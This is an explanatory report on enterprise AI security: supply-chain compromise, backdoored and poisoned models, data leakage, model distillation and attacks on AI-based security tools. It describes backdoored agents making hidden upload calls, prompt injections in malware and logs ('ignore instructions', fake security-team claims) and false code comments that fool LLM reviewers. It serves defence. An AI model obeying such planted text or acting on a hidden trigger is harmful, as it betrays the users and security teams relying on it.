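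Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a campaign that had compromised Trivy, a security scanner, on March 19. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated system that builds and releases their software. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, confirmed that the attack came through Trivy, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. The attackers gained control of a maintainer's account, so the malicious versions appeared on LiteLLM's official page under its usual name.

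The malicious code searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and keys, including those for cloud services. It also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and installed a way for the attackers to return. One of its files had a name ending in ".pth", and Python processes such files whenever it starts. Running any Python program on the machine could trigger the theft, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

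According to it-daily, PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, and the security company CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations. That figure covers the whole campaign, not only the LiteLLM attack, and includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

Much of the cost to a company that had installed either version was staff time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the software-security company Sonatype advised removing the package, replacing every credential it might have reached and searching for anything it left behind. Rebuilding the affected systems was often the safest choice. If the invoice agent had run on an affected machine, the company would have had to replace the agent's credentials for the purchasing database, the mailbox and the model supplier, even without evidence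 that anyone had used them.

The thieves did not have to fool a model in this attack, so defences against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Limited, short-lived credentials would have made what they stole less useful to them.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. The NSA wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, and much of it concerns provenance, meaning where data came from and who has changed it since.

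The agencies recommend recording this history in a ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them unnoticed. They also advise detecting changes with hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Altering even one character of a file produces a different hash. If the invoice company stores the hash of its approved fine-tuning examples, its software can recalculate the hash before training and stop if the two don't match.

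A hash stored beside the file offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem because creating one requires a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved exactly this file. Under the guidance, the original data carries a signature, and each person who revises the data signs the new version. An investigator can then find out who introduced a suspicious example.

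Neither method can detect poisoned data that was already present at signing. If a contractor adds doctored invoices on Monday and the data owner signs the collection on Tuesday, every later check will pass. The LiteLLM attack exposed a related weakness, because a signature made automatically by a hijacked release system would also have been valid. The guidance therefore tells companies to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before storing it, and to sign it at that point.

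Companies that buy a model can't inspect most of its training data, so the agencies recommend that they ask the developer to certify that it contained no "known compromised data". The certification gives the developer a reason to keep good records and may help the buyer in a later dispute. It doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered, such as the prose documents that Hu and colleagues used.

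### An AI bill of materials and a waiting period

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, companies needed to know at once whether they used the library. Many programs install other programs automatically, so a team may depend on a library that none of its members chose. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, libraries and tools in an AI system. For the invoice agent, it would include:

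- the exact version of the model, its supplier and the hash of its file if the company runs it
- the fine-tuning examples, with their version and owner
- the document collections the agent searches
- every software library, including those that other libraries installed
- each tool connector and the account it uses

A security team can search this list in minutes when a supplier announces a problem. The list doesn't prevent an attack, and it misleads people if it records what developers planned to install rather than what is running. The build system should generate it each time the agent changes.

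Companies can prevent many package attacks by fixing, or "pinning", the versions they use. The build system then installs only files whose hashes match an approved list. A company that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 would not have installed the malicious versions by accident. A rule against installing releases less than a week old would have had the same effect, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions after 40 minutes. Such a rule also delays urgent security updates, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions.

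The same approach works for data. A company can hold new supplier documents in quarantine, where the assistant doesn't search them, until software has checked their source and format and the data owner has approved any change to a rule or a bank account. Quarantine is less useful for fine-tuning data if staff inspect each delivery separately. Because of the effect Clarke and colleagues found, staff should also test a model trained on the combined data, using the names, dates and file paths it will process in use.

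### Scanning for backdoors

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of guessing it. In February, Microsoft (2026) published research on a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameter files anyone can download. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce text it memorised in training, which may include poisoned examples. It then searches that text for short phrases, scores them by how strongly they change the model's internal activity and output, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models because it needs the model's files. A company that rents its model has to rely on the supplier to scan it.

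The method suits triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a rival technique, tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and a scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in its samples.

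Scanners can also raise false alarms. A different scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), identified all three backdoored models in a small test but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious". If an expert has to review every clean model, the scanner saves little work.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways to catch their own backdoor. Safety benchmarks could not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Running a model with unusually high randomness sometimes made the hidden call appear without the trigger. Comparing the model's parameters with those of a clean version also worked, but it required training the clean version in the same way, which few customers could do.

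Their most practical defence checks each tool call before it runs, without examining the model's internals. A small classifier passes the calls it classifies as critical to an LLM, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies them. The defence caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. An invoice company whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day would get about 173 false alarms daily. All the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other attacks.

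A simple network rule can do part of this job. If the invoice agent's network allows connections only to the mail server, the purchasing database and the payment system, an upload to any other address fails, whether a backdoor, a poisoned note or a malicious library triggered the upload.

### Records that data governance teams already keep

Data governance teams keep lineage records for reports and regulators. These records show where a dataset came from, what changed it and who owns it. Several controls against tampering need the same information.

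| Control | Existing data governance record it can use | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance ledger | Source of each dataset and its later changes | Signatures, and protection against deleting entries |
| Hashes and signatures | Name of the owner who may approve a version | Keys and automatic checks, usually run by security staff |
| Quarantine of new documents | Owner, classification and approved sources | A block that keeps unapproved documents out of the search index |
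| AI bill of materials | Catalogue of datasets | Models, libraries, connectors and their versions |
| Labels on an agent's memory | Rules on which sources are authoritative | The source of each note the agent saves |
| Pinned packages and safer file formats | None | A list of approved software and formats |
| Backdoor scanning | None | The model's files and specialist staff |

Lineage records often end at a database or a report. To trace poisoning, the company has to extend them to each model it fine-tunes and each search index it builds. Suppose the data owner finds 800 doctored invoices in data collected last spring. The original record shows which contractor supplied them, but the company needs the extended record to find which models it trained on them and now has to replace.

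## How do secrets leak from AI systems?

An AI system can reveal confidential data even if nobody attacks it. An employee might ask an ordinary question and get an answer drawn from a file they should not be able to open. Microsoft calls this oversharing and lists it among the most common risks for companies that introduce Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Copilot can search everything its user has permission to read.

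### Files shared too widely

Suppose HR at the invoice company put a salary spreadsheet on an internal site in 2019. Five managers needed it, and the quickest way to give them access was to share the site with "everyone except external users", a ready-made group in Microsoft's SharePoint. For years nobody else opened the file, because nobody else knew it was there. Then a warehouse worker asks the new assistant what shift supervisors earn, and the assistant finds the spreadsheet and gives the correct salaries. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns of the same problem with HR documents on such sites.

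The software should check permissions and sensitivity labels at retrieval, before any text reaches the model, because the model may not follow a rule in its system prompt such as "never discuss salaries". A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "HR confidential", that carries rules about how people and software may use a file. The search index has to store each passage with the access list and label of its source file, and the retriever drops every passage that fails either check.

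| State of the salary file | Permission check | Label check | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with everyone, no label | Passes | Nothing to check | The salaries |
| Shared with everyone, labelled "HR confidential" | Passes | Blocks | No salaries |
| Shared with five managers, no label | Blocks | Nothing to check | No salaries |

In the first case, the salaries leak even though the software works correctly, because it can only apply the permissions and labels that people have set. A security engineer can list every site that the whole company can open, but may not know which of them should be open. The HR department knows, and the data governance team knows that HR owns the file.

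Microsoft says other common causes are missing labels and folders whose permissions no longer match those of their site. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that companies should treat the repair as a project about permissions, ownership and deleting old data rather than as AI governance. It recommends first keeping Copilot out of the obviously risky areas, then using scanning tools to find the rest. This order makes sense because an administrator can exclude the HR site long before the owners of several thousand other sites have reviewed theirs.

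Labels have gaps too. Microsoft explains that Copilot can read a company's own labels but not those of other organisations, so a supplier's "confidential" label may have no effect. For some protected files, Copilot links to the file without summarising it. The retriever also has to check permissions at the time of each query, because an index that copied the access lists last night will still return files to someone who lost access this morning.

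### Answers that other people will read

Checking the user's permissions is not enough if the answer goes to somebody else. For example, a purchasing clerk might be allowed to read every supplier's prices. If the clerk asks an AI assistant to draft a reply to one supplier, the assistant could include a competing supplier's prices.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a stricter rule. If *U* is the set of people involved in an exchange and *A*(*d*) is the set of people allowed to read document *d*, then *d* may enter the context only if

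*U* ⊆ *A*(*d*)

The stricter rule requires everyone who will see the result to have access to every document behind it. The clerk would normally see a draft before sending it, but Bhatt and colleagues show that an injected instruction can make the assistant disguise a confidential figure as a harmless detail that a reviewer would approve. Output filters can miss the disguised figure for the same reason. The stricter rule prevents this leak because the figure never reaches the model.

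The rule makes the assistant less useful for writing to outsiders, who can read almost none of the company's files. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let the user approve an exception when the assistant only prepares a draft. They also acknowledge that access lists can be wrong, so the rule would not have protected the salary spreadsheet from other employees.

### Hidden context exposure

Hidden context exposure, which is on OWASP's 2026 list, occurs when an AI system leaks text from its context that users should not see. SC Media reports that this includes system prompts, tool descriptions and policy information. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* adds retrieved text and any other rules the application inserts.

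In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, a developer puts an API key, which works like a password for an outside service, into a system prompt. An attacker gets the model to repeat the prompt, then uses the key without going through the model. Telling the model to keep the key secret only adds an instruction to the context, which still contains the key. A filter that searches the model's answers for the key can miss it if the model spells it backwards or puts spaces between the characters.

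The key did not have to be in the model's context, because the program that calls the tool can add it separately. Access rules belong outside the prompt too. In another SecureFlag scenario, the prompt sends customers with a certain membership code to a premium service. Anyone who learns the code can claim to be one of these customers, unless the application itself checks their account.

If the prompt holds no secrets and no access rules, exposing it does little direct harm but may still help an attacker prepare the next step. For example, a list of the invoice agent's tools and their parameters would show the attacker which tool call to request in an injected email.

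Tool results and memory can't all be withheld from the model, because it often needs some of their contents. If the purchasing database returns a supplier's whole record when the agent requested only a delivery date, the agent could repeat the supplier's bank details in its answer. The tool should return only the date. The company should store memory separately for each user or group, so that a clerk's note about dropping a supplier can't appear in the company chatbot's answers to that supplier.

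Coker reports that sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's 2026 LLM list, typically starts when users accidentally enter personal data, financial data or passwords. The system later exposes the data in conversations with other users. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, which published a list of 21 data risks in March 2026, lists leaks between users separately as "multi-user conversation bleed". The LLM list also covers a related weakness in search indexes shared by several customers, which may let one customer infer what is in another's documents even though both have to log in.

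### What a model remembers from its training

Some leaks come from the model's parameters, which can encode passages of training text closely enough for the model to reproduce them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because researchers used different models and methods.

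*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ordinary prompts with deliberate extraction in three models whose training data is public, and searched all of that data for matches to each output. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 9.0–13.6% did. Most of that text came from other documents, and the models correctly continued the prompted document only 1.0–2.2% of the time. The models had not been post-trained as assistants, and such training could raise or lower these rates.

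Short secrets seem easier to recover. *Leak It* (2026) tested Pythia-6.9B, from an older family of open models, on 500 documents from its training data. It prompted the model with the text just before an email address or phone number in each document. In 32 tries per document, the model produced the exact address or number for 83 of them (16.6%), excluding any it also produced after unrelated text. Someone who already has part of a record may therefore be able to get the rest.

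A capable model can complete a passage correctly by guessing predictable wording, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B complete passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced 10-token endings 7.54% of the time for passages in its training data and 1.84% of the time for comparable passages outside it, which suggests that about 24% of the apparent leaks were guesses. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, so guessing explains very little of the longer matches.

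Commercial models have safeguards against revealing their training data, but they don't always work. In tests in August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of a few books from one model, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Famous books are an extreme case because so many copies and quotations of them are online. A company's price list would rarely appear in public training data. It is more likely to enter a model when the company fine-tunes one.

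Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how repetition affects that risk. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. Of the items that appeared 10 times, they recovered 64% from Llama 3.2 1B and 88% from Gemma 2 2B, but almost none from Gemma 3 1B. A level of repetition that is safe in one model may therefore not be safe in another. A company can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from its fine-tuning data, which matters for invoices because a supplier's phone number may appear on hundreds of them.

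Deduplication doesn't stop a model from paraphrasing what it learned. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend giving a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training data. The invoice company could train a model on the purchasing department's files for that department alone, or train one on files open to all staff and let everyone use it. Microsoft, where Bhatt and colleagues work, uses a version of this rule in its Copilot Tuning product. Retrieval is usually the better choice for confidential facts, because a retriever can check who is asking, whereas a model's parameters have no access list.

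### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Sometimes the fact that a record was used to train a model is itself a secret. If a company fine-tuned a model on disciplinary cases, anyone who could show that an employee's file was among them would learn something damaging about that employee, even without recovering any of the file's text.

A membership inference test looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular record. The tester measures how well the model predicts the record's text and compares the result with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on it. The comparison is needed because some text is easy for any model to predict. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) explains that some of the strongest methods need tens or hundreds of reference models, which is impractical for a large LLM. Others need only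 one or two.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its method of identifying training records. AUC is the chance that the method scores a random training record higher than a random outside record, so random guessing would give 0.5. On one dataset, the method found 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

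Even with that low error rate, most positive results can be false. If an attacker tests 10,000 records and 100 of them were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag 99. An attacker learns more from a positive result if they already have good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was in the training data.

Companies could run such tests on their own models before release, but a good score would not show that nobody can extract the data. Noor and colleagues found that the window-based method barely predicted which addresses and numbers they could recover from their own models, with an AUC of 0.544. They recommend attempting the extraction as well.

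### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

For example, *S* could be all the models that complete Anna's phone number correctly. The formula limits how much more likely such a model becomes when Anna's record is in the data. The probability can rise by a factor of about 1.1 if epsilon (ε) is 0.1, and about 148 if it is 5. Delta (δ) is a small amount added to the limit, such as 1 in 100,000.

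The formula also limits how accurate membership tests can be. If a test wrongly flags 1% of records that were not in the training data, then, ignoring δ, it can correctly flag at most *e*^ε × 1% of training records. That is 1.1% for an ε of 0.1, 2.7% for 1 and 20% for 3. For an ε of 5 the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit.

The usual method, DP-SGD, restricts how far each example can change the parameters at each training step and then adds random noise. The noise hides individual records but also obscures useful patterns. Noor and colleagues measured this cost with an epsilon of 5, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

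| Model | Copies at which they recovered at least half the secrets without DP-SGD | Accuracy without DP-SGD | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | More than 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Random guessing would score about 33%, so the private version of VaultGemma had learned nothing useful for this task. However, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts on the private models succeeded, even for secrets that appeared 50 times in the training data. Limiting each example's influence on training without adding noise barely reduced accuracy, but Noor and colleagues then recovered every secret from Llama when the secrets appeared 50 times.

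The perfect result is a measurement, not a guarantee. The formula covers a change of only one record. Ten copies of a phone number are ten records, so the factor for all of them rises from *e*^5 to *e*^50, which is too large to be useful. Bhatt and colleagues raise the same objection for companies, whose secrets are often spread over many related documents. The experiments covered only models with one or two billion parameters, and larger models may lose less accuracy.

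### Copying a model through its queries

An attacker who wants a model's abilities more than its data can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Developers call this distillation and often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

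Fortune (2026) reported the claims as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in them and used them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. The number of accounts a copier needs is roughly

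accounts = queries wanted ÷ (daily limit × days)

With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, collecting a million answers in 30 days takes about 333 accounts. The limit would stop a lone student but not the reseller Anthropic describes, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Accounts in the three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which many honest customers would exceed.

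Monitoring therefore has to compare accounts. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that copiers abused most, which makes those accounts harder to get.

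Rate limits work better for a company whose users can't easily open new accounts. If only approved suppliers can submit invoices to the fraud classifier, a limit of 50 a day would seriously slow anyone trying to copy it. The company could also return only "accepted" or "needs review" instead of an exact fraud score, from which a copier would learn more with each query.

### Shadow AI

Employees can also leak secrets through shadow AI, which means AI tools they use without the company's approval or knowledge. Suppose a clerk pastes a supplier contract into a free chatbot, through a personal account, to get a summary. The chatbot's provider now has the contract, and the company has no record of the disclosure, no agreement with the provider about keeping the text or training on it, and no way to delete it.

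Older data-loss tools often miss text that employees type or paste into a chatbot in a browser. Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software, explains that these tools watch file transfers, email attachments and USB drives instead. It also reports that research and development material makes up about a third of the data that healthcare organisations send to AI tools, which suggests that people paste valuable work as well as routine emails. This figure is a share of the data sent, so it doesn't measure how many employees paste such work or how often. Such measurements also have to come from organisations that monitor pasting, which may differ from those that don't.

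Blocking known chatbot sites is quick and makes sense for computers that handle the most sensitive data. But it doesn't cover personal phones, new tools not yet on the blocklist, or AI features inside software the company already allows. A clerk who still has a long contract to summarise may photograph it and use a chatbot on a personal phone. The company's logs would then show fewer chatbot visits, which could be mistaken for fewer leaks.

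An approved tool gives the clerk a safer way to do the same job. The company can require a company login, keep its own logs, and negotiate how long the provider keeps the text and whether the provider may train on it. But employees will keep using other tools if the approved one is much worse, and an approved assistant that searches company files brings back the oversharing problem.

It is better for most companies to offer an approved tool first and then block the main alternatives, because employees have less reason to evade a block when they have something else to use. This is an argument about incentives, which a company could test by giving one department an approved tool and only blocking sites in a similar one, then using browser monitoring to count how often people in each paste labelled text into other tools. The company should also run an anonymous survey, since browser monitoring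 can't detect what people do on their phones.

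## Can attackers fool the AI in a company's own security tools?

Many tools that detect leaks and intrusions are themselves AI systems. A malware detector estimates how likely a file is to be harmful. An email filter does the same for messages, a fraud model scores payments, and an identity check compares a face on camera with a passport photograph. Security teams also use AI to sort large numbers of alerts, look for harmful behaviour in source code and lock down systems during an attack, as Megas and colleagues describe.

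Fooling one of these models can make the rest of an attack easier. If the invoice company's malware detector lets a harmful file through, the file may run on a clerk's computer with the clerk's access, and the limits on the invoice agent won't stop it.

### Changing a file or an email without spoiling it

A malware detector typically gives each file *x* a score *s*(*x*) and blocks the file if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. To evade it, an attacker looks for a way *G* of altering a blocked file so that

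*s*(*G*(*x*)) < *τ*, and *G*(*x*) still does what *x* did

Attackers can make larger changes to a program than to an image, because hardly anyone looks at a program's bytes. But they have to keep the program working, which is difficult because one wrong byte can stop it from starting.

A phishing email has a similar constraint. If a criminal replaces every suspicious phrase with a harmless one, the email may get past the filter but fail to persuade the recipient. A fraudulent payment must still deliver money to the fraudster, who can choose an invoice's amount and wording but can't easily give a new bank account a long payment history. A fraud model that gives more weight to the account's history is therefore harder to evade, though it will also delay more payments to genuine new suppliers.

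Most attackers can only submit files to a malware detector and see its verdicts. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes programs that automate this by altering a file, testing it and trying again. These programs are usually slower than attacks that use the model's internals, but the files they produce may be more likely to get past other detectors.

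### The Cylance bypass and later tests

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They added text from a video game to the end of known malicious files. The product then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, and all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*.

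CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) explains that Cylance's model contained an unusual feature for recognising trusted programs and relied too heavily on particular strings of text. The bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. The flaw was still serious because an unskilled attacker could use it without rewriting any malware.

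BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining features in similar ways. It based this expectation on attacks against image recognition and knew of no public evidence about whether files were harder to manipulate than images.

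Later tests provide some of that evidence. Košťál and Jureček used five malware-altering programs on two large collections of real Windows malware. The results depended heavily on the detector:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| EMBER, a research classifier from 2018 | Altered versions of 98.4% of the files it had detected got past it in one collection, and 92.2% in the other |
| EMBER2024, its successor | The altering programs had a relatively low success rate |
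| Ten leading antivirus products | Most resisted the altered files, but a few were less resilient |
| All 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning site | Some were highly vulnerable |

The successor also detected 97.6% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, while the 2018 model detected 42.1%. A company that still relies on an old model would therefore miss many malicious files that nobody had disguised.

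Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still ran, so some of the 98.4% that passed the classifier may have been broken. The antivirus results may also differ from what a customer would see, because vendors can configure their engines differently on VirusTotal.

An attack's success against one detector is a poor guide to its success against another. In earlier work that Košťál and Jureček review, the program AMG evaded the EMBER detector 53.84% of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. The developers of another program, MalwareTotal, reported that it evaded two commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. Leading detectors have become harder to evade since 2019, but a buyer can't assume a particular product resists such attacks because others do.

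### Security assistants that read attackers' text

Security teams use LLM assistants to summarise logs, explain suspicious files and review code. Much of this material comes from attackers. A web server's log, for example, records the address each visitor requested and the name their browser gave, both of which the visitor can choose. An attacker can therefore put text into the assistant's context just by visiting the website, which makes indirect prompt injection unusually easy.

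Early attempts to fool these tools were crude. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware containing a command for any AI analyst to ignore its instructions and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The command failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The malware seemed half-finished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

More recent malware tries to stop the analysis altogether. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals data from Macs, which the researchers link with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired login, intended to make an AI analyst give up. The security company ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script was a request for help building a nuclear weapon.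 The group apparently hoped that an LLM would refuse the request and never read the malicious code below it. Neither report establishes that these attempts fooled a scanner.

Researchers have had more success fooling AI with false explanations than with commands. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified as malicious and added text presenting each as part of a legitimate product. Gemini then rated 30 of them harmless. It changed none of its verdicts when the added text instead ordered it to.

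GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did not rate any of the 35 files harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71.4% of them less serious than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 42.9% that way. These figures probably overstate the effect of the added text. Choi and colleagues selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them as merely suspicious even before the text was added.

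False explanations can also fool AI code reviewers. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in another paper called *ALIBI*, had a coding agent write programs with a real security flaw and add comments claiming the flaw was harmless. Some comments cited invented results from well-known testing tools. Four research detectors caught 105 to 115 of the 125 flaws before the comments were added, but missed 91% to 100% of those afterward.

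The attacker in this test could read each detector's explanation and revise the comments over five rounds. The detectors used small or older models, such as GPT-4o, so the rates may be lower with current models. The result is still a good reason not to show a detector's full reasoning to whoever submits the code.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) gives a less alarming picture. In March 2026 the company found that some of the small programs it hosts for customers contained thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. It then added similar comments to 100 programs it knew to be abusive and tested seven models. Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but most of the others detected at least as many programs as before. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more programs than they had with none, because so many assurances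 looked suspicious.

Cloudflare's results may differ from the *ALIBI* results because of how well the text fitted the code. Cloudflare's comments were repetitive and general, while the two *ALIBI* papers used claims that explained the particular behaviour a model would flag as suspicious.

Logs leave less room for a detailed story, but Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that short messages could be enough. They planted text in synthetic security logs and asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to do three jobs. They averaged the results over four kinds of planted text:

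| Job | Average success without a defence | Average with the strongest defence | Most effective text, without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an event as harmful or harmless | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| Summarise an incident | 38% | 16% | 96% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 8% | 39% |

A false claim to be from the security team was the most effective way to make the model mislabel an event, while direct commands to ignore instructions failed every time. Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model could leave out the attack without calling the event harmless, so software that checks only for a wrong label would miss nearly all of these failures. Analysts need a link from each summary to the original log entries, and should read those entries for serious alerts.

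### Synthetic voices and faces

A remote identity check usually uses one model to compare the face on camera with the photograph in an identity document, and another to estimate whether the camera is filming a live person. An attacker can try to pass as somebody else by holding a synthetic video up to the camera or sending it to the software in place of the camera's signal. Voice checks accept a caller whose voice is close enough to a stored recording, so an attacker looks for audio that the model will accept as somebody else's voice.

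Attackers can also use synthetic media to get a payment approved without defeating a security model, because approvals often rely on a person recognising a colleague. Arup, a British engineering company, confirmed in May 2024 that criminals had used fake voices and images to defraud it. An employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

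Software that detects synthetic media might have helped, but it often does worse on new fakes than on the ones its developers used. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, is a test set of material that had circulated online. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images on this set than on older ones. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so these figures are better evidence of how badly laboratory scores can mislead than of how well today's products work.

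When someone on a video call asks for an urgent transfer, it is safer for the clerk to hang up and call that person on the number in the company directory than to judge whether the voice or face is real. Even a perfect imitation won't pass this check unless the criminal also controls that phone or has altered the directory. The call takes a few minutes and may annoy an executive who really is in a hurry, so the company should require it for every payment above a set amount rather than leave clerks to decide whether to challenge their boss.

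### Defences that don't depend on one model

A company can use several detectors so that a file which fools one may be caught by another. The benefit depends on how often they fail together:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A missed)

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the same attacks fool both. Two LLMs that read the same comments are likely to share some failures. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested one system in which several agents debated whether code was safe. Under attack, it missed every flaw it had previously caught, and the agent assigned to defend the code repeated the attacker's false claims.

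Detectors of different kinds are a better choice, though they can share failures too. The text that Choi and colleagues added to mislead LLMs also got 10 of 39 detected files past Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program. The added material changed the features Defender looks for, rather than misleading it through the meaning of the text. Checks at different points help more. An email filter examines how a file arrived, an antivirus program examines its contents, and a behaviour monitor examines what the file does when it runs.

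Some of these checks need no model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a blog post about malware written to disrupt AI scanners, notes that pattern matching and rules about behaviour still work on such files. Software can also verify a program's digital signature instead of letting an LLM accept the program's description of who made it. Choi and colleagues recommend this because Gemini still rated 15 of the 35 malicious files harmless after they warned it in the prompt to treat text in the files as unverified claims, down from 29 without the warning.

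Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code before a model reviews it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru disagree, because earlier research found that comments help models detect flaws. They used a separate LLM to remove only the comments that a reader could not verify from the code, and this gave the best protection of the four defences they tried. A company could also review the code once with comments and once without, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. That would roughly double the cost of each review.

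Developers can retrain a detector on attacks that have fooled it. This is expensive because experts have to label the new examples correctly, and the vendor has to check that the new version doesn't raise too many false alarms. Attackers can then look for another weakness, so developers have to keep retraining the detector. Labelling mistakes can also make it worse. When Košťál and Jureček added mislabelled altered malware to a classifier's training data, the share of altered malware that evaded it rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, even though the mislabelled files were only 0.5% of the data. Attackers could cause such mistakes if a vendor's detector automatically learns from files that customers mark as safe.

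Limiting what an AI assistant may do helps even when its model is out of date. The invoice company could let its security assistant raise the priority of an alert but require a person or a fixed rule to close one. An attacker who fools the assistant could then delay an investigation but not cancel it. However, staff would have to look at more harmless alerts.

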